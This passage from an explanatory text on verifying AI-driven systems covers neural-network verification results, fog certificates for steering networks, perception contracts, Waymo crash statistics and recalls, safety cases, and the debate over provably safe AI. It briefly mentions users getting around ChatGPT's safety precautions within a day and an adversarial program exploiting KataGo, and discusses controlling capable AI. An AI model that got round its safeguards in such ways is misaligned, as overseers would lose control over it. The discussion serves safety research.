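| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
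| Larger photographs, 200 classes | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Object detection | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Network with 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

These networks are large by the standards of 2017, but their size alone is a poor guide to what a proof covers. Some checks on the network with 138 million parameters let only one pixel change. The object detector is simplified and takes images of 52 × 52 pixels, and its specification requires only that at least one box still identifies the same object. The traffic-sign networks use weights of +1 and −1 to save memory and energy, and no program in the competition proved any check on them. However, the organisers of some image tasks had removed the easiest checks, so the success rates for those tasks understate what the tools can do on ordinary examples.

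Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this lowers their accuracy. In one set of networks that classify small photographs, a network trained for ε = 2/255 labelled 84% of test images correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 66%. With ε = 8/255, the same architecture labelled 57% correctly, with proofs for 35%.

Verifiers can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect answers or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 programs, including 955 for an early prototype and one for the winner. A method that is sound in theory can fail through programming errors, or because a computer rounds numbers that the mathematics treats as exact. False proofs are hard to detect when nobody knows a counterexample. One program, ACT, reported all 200 checks on the vision transformers as proved, 77 more than the winner, but it gave ten wrong answers on other tasks.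 The organisers eventually aim to require proofs that a separate program can check. The second-placed program, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, although its creators built it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code.

### From pixels back to a few numbers

A proof of local robustness does not show that a car will stay in its lane at dusk. To prove anything about dusk, a verifier needs a set of images that look like dusk, preferably a set that a few numbers can describe.

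Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, survey several ways to construct such a set. One is to model the camera geometrically, so that the vehicle's position determines the image. In one study that did this, the largest analysis took about an hour, with scenes of up to 800 triangle edges. Another way is to train a second network to generate plausible images from a few numbers, such as an aircraft's position on a taxiway, and to verify both networks as a single network. The guarantee then covers only images the second network can generate.

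Ghalan and colleagues use a simpler construction. They capture a clear image and a foggy image from exactly the same position in a driving simulator, CARLA, and blend them pixel by pixel:

x(s) = x_clear + s × (x_fog − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

At s = 0 the image is clear, at s = 1 it shows the simulator's fog at full strength, and in between it is a mixture of the two. Ghalan and colleagues do the same for night and low sun. The verifier has only one unknown number per position, however many pixels the image has, so it can split the range of s as in the example with two ReLUs. They use 16 pieces and the basic form of CROWN. With four pieces, one case came out at 1.07 times their limit. α-CROWN took much longer and hardly improved the bounds.

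### Four small networks on two roads

The networks in this study steer a simulated Tesla Model 3 as it drives at a constant 20 mph (about 9 m/s), using only a front camera. For each of two roads, a highway and an urban arterial road with tighter corners, Ghalan and colleagues trained one network on clear images and another on clear, foggy, night and low-sun images. Each network learned to imitate a larger one. The highway networks have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLUs, and the arterial networks have 50,944 and 101,888.

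The car is 2.16 metres wide and the lane 3.5 metres, so a centred car has 0.67 metres of room on each side. To turn this into a limit on steering, Ghalan and colleagues calculate how far a constant steering error Δ carries the car sideways in T seconds at speed v:

sideways distance = v² × T² × Δ / (2L)

where L is the distance between the axles, 3 metres. They set T to 1.85 seconds, which gives a tolerance of about 0.84 degrees at the wheels. They obtained the value of T by observing how much steering error it took for laps on the highway to leave the lane, and reused it on the arterial road.

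For each position, the verifier bounds how far any strength s can move the steering from its value in the clear image. The arterial road has 133 positions, about 14 metres apart. Ghalan and colleagues average over the lap, reasoning that a brief error in one direction usually cancels out. A network gets a certificate for fog if the average stays within the tolerance even when every position has its own worst strength.

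Testing ten strengths at each position in every combination would take 10¹³³ laps. The verifier can instead check each position separately, because the strength at one position does not affect the steering computed at another. The worst average is therefore the average of the worst values at each position. With 16 pieces for each of 133 positions, this takes 2,128 small calculations, which run in a few minutes.

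Ghalan and colleagues compared the certificates with three simulated laps per case at full strength. The table leaves out clear weather, where the deviation is zero by definition.

| Road | Training images | Condition | Largest distance from lane centre | Certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | Fog | 0.40 m | Yes |
| Highway | Clear only | Night | Left the lane | No |
| Highway | Clear only | Low sun | Left the lane | No |
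| Highway | All four conditions | Fog | 0.11 m | Yes |
| Highway | All four conditions | Night | 0.26 m | Yes |
| Highway | All four conditions | Low sun | 0.16 m | Yes |
| Arterial | Clear only | Fog | Left the lane | No |
| Arterial | Clear only | Night | Left the lane | No |
| Arterial | Clear only | Low sun | Left the lane | No |
| Arterial | All four conditions | Fog | 0.59 m | No |
| Arterial | All four conditions | Night | 0.30 m | No |
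| Arterial | All four conditions | Low sun | 0.67 m | Yes |

Ten of the 12 verdicts match the results of the laps. The six matches on the highway are weaker evidence than they seem, because the tolerance was fitted to laps on that road. On the arterial road, the only certified network used all the available room, to the nearest centimetre.

### Fog that is worse at 0.41 than at full strength

The arterial network trained only on clear images had an average steering error of 0.69 times the tolerance in fog at full strength, so it would have passed a check at that strength alone. Its largest error at any single strength was 1.01 times the tolerance, at s = 0.41. The pattern was similar in low sun, with errors of 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times at s = 0.60. The worst case can thus lie between two tested conditions, as it did in the network with two ReLUs.

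The laps took place in full-strength fog, so the car never received an image with s = 0.41. They therefore do not support Ghalan and colleagues' claim that these intermediate strengths explain why the car left its lane on every lap. At full strength, the average error was within the tolerance and the car still left its lane. The study shows that checking only full strength can miss the largest computed error, and that an error within the tolerance does not guarantee that the car stays in its lane.

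Averaging is a possible reason. Suppose fog causes a steering error of five times the tolerance at two neighbouring positions in a bend and none elsewhere. The average over 133 positions is 10/133, or 0.08 of the tolerance, so the network gets a certificate. But by the study's formula, an error of five times the tolerance lasting 1.85 seconds moves the car 3.3 metres sideways. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a stricter test based on the worst image, but it rejected networks that drove well.

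The figure of 1.01 also depends on the fitted constant T. The tolerance is proportional to 1/T², so if T were 1.84 seconds instead of 1.85, the error at s = 0.41 would be just within the tolerance. The result for low sun is much less sensitive to T. Ghalan and colleagues report that their verdicts for the highway hold over a wide range of T, but that range is not evidence about the arterial road.

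### Two clean drives without a certificate

The arterial network trained on all four conditions stayed in its lane in fog and at night, but it was not certified for either. Ghalan and colleagues found specific patterns of strengths for which the network's actual average steering error was 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night, so no sound method could have certified it, even with a tighter bound.

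Both verdicts can be right because they concern different conditions. In the simulator, fog has the same strength along the whole road, and no single strength pushed the average beyond the tolerance. The certificate has to cover every pattern, including light fog at one position, dense fog 14 metres further on and moderate haze after that, each chosen to push the steering in the same direction. Real fog is sometimes patchy, but it is very unlikely to have the worst strength at every position, and darkness that varies this way is even harder to imagine. The refusals are therefore correct, but for a set that includes many conditions no car will meet.

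### Where the blend differs from fog

The set also leaves out conditions that cars meet. In a blend with s = 0.5, every pixel is halfway between its clear and foggy values, but real fog hides distant objects much more than near ones. Suppose dense fog hides 99% of the light from a distant lorry. In the usual formula for fog, the share of light that gets through falls exponentially with density, so fog half as dense lets through 10% (the square root of 1%) and still hides 90%. The blend at s = 0.5 hides only about 50%. Real fog may never look like the blend at s = 0.41, and nobody has driven the car through fog of intermediate strength to see whether it fails.

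Ghalan and colleagues tried that formula for fog. It matched the simulator's images fairly well, but the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the simulator's own fog, so they abandoned it.

The proofs could not cover rain because the simulator draws it with random variation, which a blend of two fixed images cannot represent. They also leave out intersections. The highway route stops before reaching one, and a conventional controller drove the car through the two on the arterial road.

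Most importantly, the images come from fixed positions along the lap. If fog makes the car drift half a metre to the left, the camera records a different view, and the network may then correct the error or make it worse. The calculation does not model this feedback and instead assumes that an error lasts 1.85 seconds, a number taken from driving. The certificate is a proof about the network's steering output on a precisely defined set of images, and it does not prove that the car stays in its lane.

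### A contract for imperfect perception

Sayan Mitra and his colleagues at the University of Illinois developed an approach that addresses the whole loop and needs no formula over pixels. It relies on a perception contract, a statement of how far the network's estimate may be from the truth. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this to a speedometer that is never wrong by more than 5 mph. A driver can obey the speed limit by keeping the reading at least 5 mph below the limit, without knowing how the speedometer works.

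The method first proves that the controller keeps the vehicle safe as long as every estimate from the network satisfies the contract. It then measures how often the estimates satisfy the contract, using data from a simulator or instrumented test drives, where the true position is known.

A simple lane-keeping controller shows where such a contract comes from. Let d be the car's distance from the middle of the lane, positive to the left and negative to the right, and suppose it must stay between −0.6 and 0.6 metres. The network estimates d with an error e, and at each step the controller moves the car back by half the estimated distance:

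d_new = d − ½(d + e) = ½d − ½e

The size of d_new is at most ½|d| + ½|e|. It is therefore at most 0.6 whenever

|e| ≤ 1.2 − |d|

This inequality is the contract. If it holds at every step, a car that starts within 0.6 metres of the middle stays within that distance. The proof uses the same kind of induction as for the two robots that take turns. The permitted error is 1.2 metres in the middle of the lane but only 0.6 metres at the edge. A single limit for all positions would have to be 0.6 metres, which would rule out a network that is less accurate in the middle, where accuracy matters less.

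The contract relates the estimate to the car's true position, but no formula gives that position from the image. Mitra and colleagues note that tools such as those in the verification competition therefore cannot prove that a network satisfies the contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), a more recent paper on the method, acknowledges that it still relies on data for this part.

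### Lane keeping with LaneNet

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to a simulated car on a straight road. A neural network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in camera images of 512 × 256 pixels, which contain 393,216 colour values. Further software uses LaneNet's output to calculate the car's distance from the middle of the lane and the angle between its heading and the lane. A standard steering controller uses only these two numbers, so the proof has to deal with two uncertain quantities instead of 393,216.

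To construct the contract, Hsieh and colleagues compared LaneNet's estimates with the true values and fitted a simple formula to its typical errors. Around each typical estimate, they then computed the largest set of estimates that would still keep the car safe. They used CBMC, a program checker, to confirm that the controller is safe with any estimate in these sets. Finally, they measured how often LaneNet's actual estimates fell inside the sets.

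In some conditions, more than 90% of the estimates matched, which still leaves up to one in ten outside the proof. The match was poor in parts of the state space, which Hsieh and colleagues attribute to the strict condition they required the controller to preserve at every step. The proof does not cover the car where the match is poor, but the car would not necessarily crash there.

The comparison also shows under which conditions a system is reliable. Engineers can start with a wide range of conditions and narrow it until the data support the contract. The remaining range is an operational design domain. Mitra and colleagues report that researchers used this procedure to find ranges of daylight and sun angles in which an automated landing system can land safely.

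A car cannot check the contract while it drives, because it would need to know its true position. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) reverses the relation by using the network's estimate to compute a set that contains the true value with high probability. The controller then allows for every value in the set. A real quadcopter landed safely on its pad with this method but failed the same task without it. *VISION-SLS* (2026) computes a vehicle's path and controller together so that the vehicle avoids places where perception is poor. In a test on a small racing car that used laser measurements instead of images, the method was safe in 100% of cases, compared with 93% for an earlier method. Its guarantee is strict, but only if the assumed limit on the perception error is correct.

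Contracts can also replace the missing formula for pedestrians. An engineer could require the network to list every pedestrian within 30 metres of the car, within half a metre of their true position. This is a precise statement about the street and the list, and people can check it on recorded drives if they know where the pedestrians were. At ten images a second, a network that meets this requirement in 99.9% of images still fails about 36 times an hour. A single failure may be harmless, because the next image arrives a tenth of a second later. But in fog, the network may miss the same pedestrian in thirty images in a row, and the proof about the controller then no longer applies.

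## What simulations and driven miles can show

Engineers can only measure how often a network satisfies a perception contract. They can also measure the behaviour of a whole car by simulating many journeys or counting crashes over many miles. This requires no formula that defines a pedestrian and no exhaustive search, but it gives a statistical guarantee instead of a proof. A proof shows that no violation can happen in the model, while a statistical guarantee limits how often violations happen, with a stated chance that the limit is wrong.

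### The same 18,400 runs for 81 states or 10¹⁸

Statistical model checking estimates the probability p that a run violates its specification. A program simulates n independent runs, checks each one, and reports the share p̂ that violate the specification. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the chance of a large error:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To keep this chance at or below δ, the program needs

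n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

About 18,400 runs, or ln(40)/0.0002, are enough to keep the error below one percentage point (ε = 0.01) with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05).

The number of states does not appear in the formula, because each run contributes only a "yes" or a "no". Two robots on nine cells have 81 joint positions and seven robots on 400 cells have more than 10¹⁸, but both teams need 18,400 runs. Sampling therefore avoids the state-space explosion, although each run of the larger team takes longer to simulate. Each run has to end, so the method can test a requirement that something "eventually" happens only if the requirement sets a deadline.

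Reducing the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many runs, so ε = 0.001 requires 1.84 million. The 10,000 simulated episodes that Farooq and Iqbal used for their drones give an ε of about 0.014 by this formula, though sharper formulas exist for rare events.

### Two testers and a cat detector

The formula assumes that the runs come from the conditions in which the system will be used. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates the error that results when they don't, using a network that classifies pictures as cats or dogs. The network recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, so its measured accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on a set of 100 cats and 900 dogs. In Germany, which has about three dogs for every four cats, the accuracy would be 90.7%. The error in both tests comes from the proportions of cats and dogs,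 so adding more pictures in the same proportions would not correct it.

Engineers often test cars in unusual combinations of conditions. This is a good way to find faults, but the share of these tests that fail does not indicate how often the car will fail on the road. Wiesbrock proposes adding probabilities to the description of an operational design domain and drawing test cases from it, and demonstrates this for driverless trains. This method requires finding out how often each condition occurs, and any condition missing from the description is treated as having a probability of zero.

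Real driving avoids this difficulty because the car meets each condition as often as it occurs on the street. However, the results apply to those streets during that period, and the miles have to be physically driven.

### Where 275 million miles comes from

Fatal crashes are so rare that a test fleet may not have any. Suppose they happen independently at a rate of λ per mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is then e^(−λn). A rate that makes this probability smaller than 5% is implausible, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is the value of λ for which e^(−λn) = 0.05:

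λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3/n equals that rate at about 275 million miles. A fleet that drove this far without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of American drivers.

Measuring a fatality rate takes many more miles than showing that it is below a given limit. To estimate the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, a fleet needs about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 fatal events, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Safer roads also require longer tests. Ghalan and colleagues cite an estimate of 6.62 billion kilometres for a motorway with one fatal crash every 662 million kilometres. Human drivers would have about ten fatal crashes over that distance, so a safer car could have a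 few and still be measurably better.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and it had already reported a pace of more than four million miles a week. Other American companies do not disclose their driverless mileage, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. Without that mileage, their crash rates cannot be compared with those of human drivers.

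Driving 275 million miles would show that Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers only if they had none over that distance. In January 2025 a speeding driver hit several cars waiting at a traffic light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. If this crash counts, the upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the required distance from 275 million to 435 million miles. Leaving it out because the Waymo was not at fault would favor Waymo, because the figure for human drivers includes deaths regardless of blame. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes.

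### Three serious crashes instead of 58

Less severe crashes are common enough to compare. The table shows Waymo's results up to June 2026, for city streets only. The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated from those counts, with the human rate taken as exact.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
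|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from reports that federal regulators require, including those that were another driver's fault. The human figures come from police reports in the same counties, with more weight on the areas where Waymo drives most. Because police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes, Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction in the last row would be 74% instead of 82%. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed 2025 paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, describes the approach and covers 56.7 million miles.

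The intervals are narrow, so chance cannot explain the difference. However, they account only for chance, and Waymo chose the benchmark. An independent comparison is therefore valuable even though it covers fewer miles.

### How many of 372 bumps count as crashes?

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study not yet published in a journal, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles in the same urban areas between 2021 and 2024, excluding motorways. The comparison was difficult mainly because Waymo had to report almost any contact, while people often do not report even substantial crashes. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

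| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Hit another vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Was hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
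| Fatal | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | – |

Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. The figure for cyclists is nearly useless on its own, since the interval runs from 62% fewer crashes to almost four times as many. Waymo's later data, with five times the mileage, show nine crashes that injured cyclists where human drivers would have had 65. The absence of fatal crashes is also weak evidence. At the human rate, the expected number in 50 million miles is about 1.1, so there was a 33% chance of having none.

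The result depends on how the researchers sorted the incidents. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents, of which the researchers judged 25 reportable and 39 "maybe" reportable, and they counted both groups. Waymo's rate would be 88% below the human rate if they had counted only the 25, and 83% above it if they had counted all 372, but using all 372 would compare every Waymo incident, however minor, with only police-reported human crashes. The researchers' choice seems reasonable and, if anything, unfavourable to Waymo, because even among the incidents they judged reportable, only 68% showed any sign of police involvement.

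The choice of human benchmark matters just as much. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues uses 1.27. Waymo's figure gives more weight to dense streets and includes the correction for unreported crashes. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area without that correction. Waymo has 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers by its own benchmark and 76% fewer by the IIHS one.

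Both comparisons include all human drivers, even drunk and exhausted ones, so they are better evidence of how Waymo's cars compare with existing traffic than of how they compare with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. But an empty car can still hit a pedestrian, and its airbags still inflate, so the empty cars cannot explain most of the difference.

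There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often on these streets. It does not extend to snow, which is rare in all the cities studied, or to other companies' cars. It is less clear whether it extends to Waymo's next software update, because Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software versions.

### A broken rule and no collisions

In the formula S‖E ⊨ φ, every update changes S, the system. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo's driving system passed 100 million miles in July 2025. On 20 August, Waymo released a version that sometimes drove past stopped school buses. Those 100 million miles were driven before the release, so they could not have shown how that version would behave.

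In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars were already designed not to block buses and other priority vehicles, and that the new version changed how they predicted what others would do. A car stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights could now treat itself as being in the way and drive on while children might be crossing. Waymo knew of 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November. It had updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November and announced a recall in December.

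There were no collisions, so this fault does not appear in any crash statistic. Averages per mile also hide faults that occur only in rare situations. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles and passes it illegally one time in ten. It averages 100,000 miles between violations, but each group of children faces a one-in-ten chance that the car won't wait. Thousands of cars with the same software can repeat the same mistake, whereas a human driver's misjudgment is limited to one car.

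At the two million miles a week that NHTSA reported, the fleet drove about 22 million miles in the eleven weeks between the August release and the start of the repair. Even with no fatal crash, the upper limit for that version alone would be 3/22,000,000, or 13.6 per 100 million miles, more than 12 times the human death rate. Adding miles from earlier versions requires assuming that the update changed nothing important.

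A model checker might have found the fault without driving. The requirement is easy to write for a car that has recognised the bus:

G (stopped ∧ bus_signalling → stay)

A car that has stopped for a signalling bus must always stay where it is. If a separate program chooses between "stay" and "make way", a checker can try every combination of reports, including the one in which the bus is signalling and the car seems to be blocking it. Making way in that case would be the same kind of priority error as in Dennis's example of the robot and the obstacle. A decision made within a large neural network would be much harder to check.

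### The answer from Michigan

The violations continued after the update. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus. According to the preliminary findings in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo.

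A proof that the car remains stopped for a signalling bus would not have prevented this if the program relies on the worker to say whether the bus is signalling. The proof would have to assume that the worker's answer is correct, just as a proof about a dark junction might assume that an answer comes quickly.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of 2,895 Waymo cars to determine whether the repair was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished the repair. Schools in Austin have documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Investigators have not yet established the causes. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*).

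Waymo issued another recall in 2026 because its cars could drive into standing water on faster roads, and one in June over how they behaved around construction zones. A fleet can have such faults and still have a low crash rate, so the crash rate would be a poor way to find them.

### Searching for the worst journey

Developers can look for faults deliberately instead of waiting for them. Falsification is a search, usually in simulation, for a run that violates the specification. Random tests would waste most of their time on uneventful journeys, so the search uses a score that shows how close each run came to a violation. For the requirement "stay at least two metres from the pedestrian", the score can be

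ρ = the smallest value of (distance − 2) during the run

A negative score means that the car violated the requirement. Suppose a simulated pedestrian steps into the road three seconds after the car appears, and the score is 4. Stepping out after 2.5 seconds lowers the score to 1.5, so the program tries an even earlier time, 2.2 seconds, and this third simulation produces a counterexample with a score of −0.3.

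Real searches vary many conditions at once, and Elimelech and colleagues describe several strategies for doing so. Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of how the score depends on the conditions, then uses it to choose the next test. Other programs grow a tree of partial runs by adding disturbances, such as a gust of wind, as the simulation proceeds. This tree method works for safety properties but not for liveness properties, which no partial run can violate.

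Elimelech and colleagues' method makes small changes to the environment, such as moving an obstacle, and re-simulates only the part of the journey that the change affects. In their experiments with a neural network that steers a car around obstacles, the method found failures more efficiently than the alternatives. It treats the network as a black box, so the network's size and design do not matter.

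If the simulator is realistic, a search that finds a failure gives engineers a specific problem to fix. Finding no failures is much harder to interpret, because the program chose its tests instead of drawing them from normal traffic, so the bound 3/n does not apply. For the same reason, ten failures in 1,000 searches would not mean that 1% of journeys fail.

The score may also give no sign that a failure is near. KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning often collapsed only just before it lost, so that estimate would have done little to guide a search. If failures occupy a billionth of the possible conditions and the score does not help locate them, a million random simulations have only a 0.1% chance of finding one. No search would have found the school-bus fault if the simulator had no stop arms or the specification covered only collisions.

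### Safety cases and the law

Because each method leaves gaps, developers combine the results of several methods in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, with evidence for each step. The claim "the car does not hit pedestrians" might rest on tests of its cameras, a proof about its braking, simulations of people stepping out from behind vans, and records of driving on real roads.

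Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether to release new software, and later uses its crash statistics to check that decision. Ghalan and colleagues mention two relevant standards, UL 4600, which covers the safety case for an autonomous product as a whole, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that remain when nothing has malfunctioned, such as a working camera that cannot see through fog. They point out that such standards depend on engineers being able to list the ways a component may fail, which is difficult for a neural network that turns images directly into steering commands.

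None of the main rules for automated driving in the UN system, the EU, the UK or the US requires a formal proof. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires documents from the manufacturer, an audit of its safety processes, and tests on tracks and roads. It does contain a requirement that a verifier could use. When a slower car cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time until impact is longer than

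v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. At a difference of 10 m/s, this is about 1.2 seconds. The authorities check the requirement with tests, which cover a limited number of speeds and distances. The draft of a broader UN regulation on automated driving also relies on a safety case, audits, tests and monitoring of cars in use.

The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles calls for similar evidence, and for evidence that any simulation used in the assessment is credible. Its example of an acceptable risk is one death per ten million hours of operation. By the 3/n bound, a fleet would have to drive 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate that level of safety. At an average of 30 km/h, that is about 560 million miles, twice Waymo's total. A manufacturer therefore cannot demonstrate that level of safety by driving the cars before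 they go on sale.

The safety standard in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is that of "careful and competent" human drivers or better. This is stricter than the average-driver benchmark used in the crash comparisons, and harder to measure because nobody records the mileage of careful drivers separately.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency approves the driving software before it goes on the road. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme in which independent assessors would review a developer's safety case. For now the agency relies mainly on crash reports, investigations and recalls. It opened its first school-bus investigation after a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta, when the faulty software version was already in use across the company's fleet, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School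 Bus Passing Problems*.

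## The case for proofs about the open world, and the objections

None of the main rules for automated driving requires a formal proof, but some researchers want the law to require something close to one for much more capable systems. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes banning artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly everything people can, unless its developers can at least quantify its safety. He compares this to the rule that a company may not sell a drug without knowing how often it causes side effects.

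*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out a detailed version of this idea. Its design has a world model (E), a safety specification (φ) and a verifier that checks S‖E ⊨ φ. The logic is familiar, but E now has to describe every effect of a powerful AI system that matters to the specification, and φ may have to rule out harm to people in general. The verifier can produce a strict proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a bound with more computing time.

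The argument has four premises:

- Testing alone cannot give enough assurance against a capable adversary.
- A world model can be good enough for the property at stake.
- People can specify harm precisely.
- A verifier can check the system, or each of its outputs, against the model and the specification.

Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023) relies on the same premises but concludes that proof is the only way to guarantee control of AGI. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, recommend developing proofs alongside testing and other methods.

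### What testers miss and attackers find

Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that proof is needed. By this theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because a computer has finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable AI may find.

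The theorem does not show that a system without a known proof is flawed. If no proof exists, something that fits the axioms violates the property, but it may not be the system that engineers built. For example, the old rule for the two robots has no proof in the model that allows slides, yet nobody can make the robots collide on a dry floor. A proof may also exist but be too long for anyone to find, as in Go.

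Experience better supports the premise. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. KataGo's weakness went unnoticed through years of public use until researchers trained a program to look for one. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, explains why an engineer learns less from test-driving software than from test-driving a car. A car that failed the way software does might drive well but explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

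There is also some evidence that proofs stop attackers. In HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, professional attackers spent a long time trying to break into vehicles with formally verified software, including a crewed helicopter. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 plan for a British research programme, that the verified components, among them the seL4 operating system core, withstood the attacks.

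Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but engineers later used a better theory of structures to cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for understanding a system instead of only testing it, but a weaker one for proofs, because bridge engineers work with estimated loads and safety margins and do not prove that a bridge will never fall.

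### A cautious model instead of an exact one

The premise about the world model has drawn the most criticism. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Andrew Dickson, who gives the example of the lander that carried NASA's Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers obtained a guarantee that its software would run as designed, but they proved nothing about the physical landing. Dickson also argues that a proof about physical events would need detailed and complete data about the initial conditions.

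Ammann, who helped write the 2024 paper, replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that only places a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature, and using it doesn't require complete data. This approach, called over-approximation, also offers a way to include people, because the modeller can allow for everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do.

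Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted and turned down co-authorship. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he calls it "risible" to claim that models of this kind can be both sound and useful. The road tests with the BMW suggest that he is too pessimistic about physical quantities. Limits on speed and braking were enough for useful proofs about the next few seconds, although somebody had to choose them. The tests do not show that a similar model could cover harm that depends on what people believe or decide.

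Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including doubt about the model in the result. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For example, a car that checks its surroundings ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee holds for the whole hour with a probability of at least 96.4%. But a proof can't establish the value of ε. By the 3/n rule, engineers would need three million steps without a model error, or about 83 hours of representative driving, to support one in a million, and about 83,000 hours to support one in a billion. The guarantee therefore again depends on testing, but of the model, which engineers can compare with reality at every step instead of waiting for a crash.

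Another reply is that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, in which case an accurate enough world model must be possible. This is unconvincing because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, while a defender's model has to cover every plan. For example, the program that beat KataGo loses to human amateurs, so it won without a general model of Go.

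Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right, and this is an advantage because an engineer can monitor a written assumption and a regulator can object to it. Proofs are therefore no worse off than other methods, but a proof that relies on a doubtful assumption still does not guarantee safety.

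### Three ways to make a DNA machine safe

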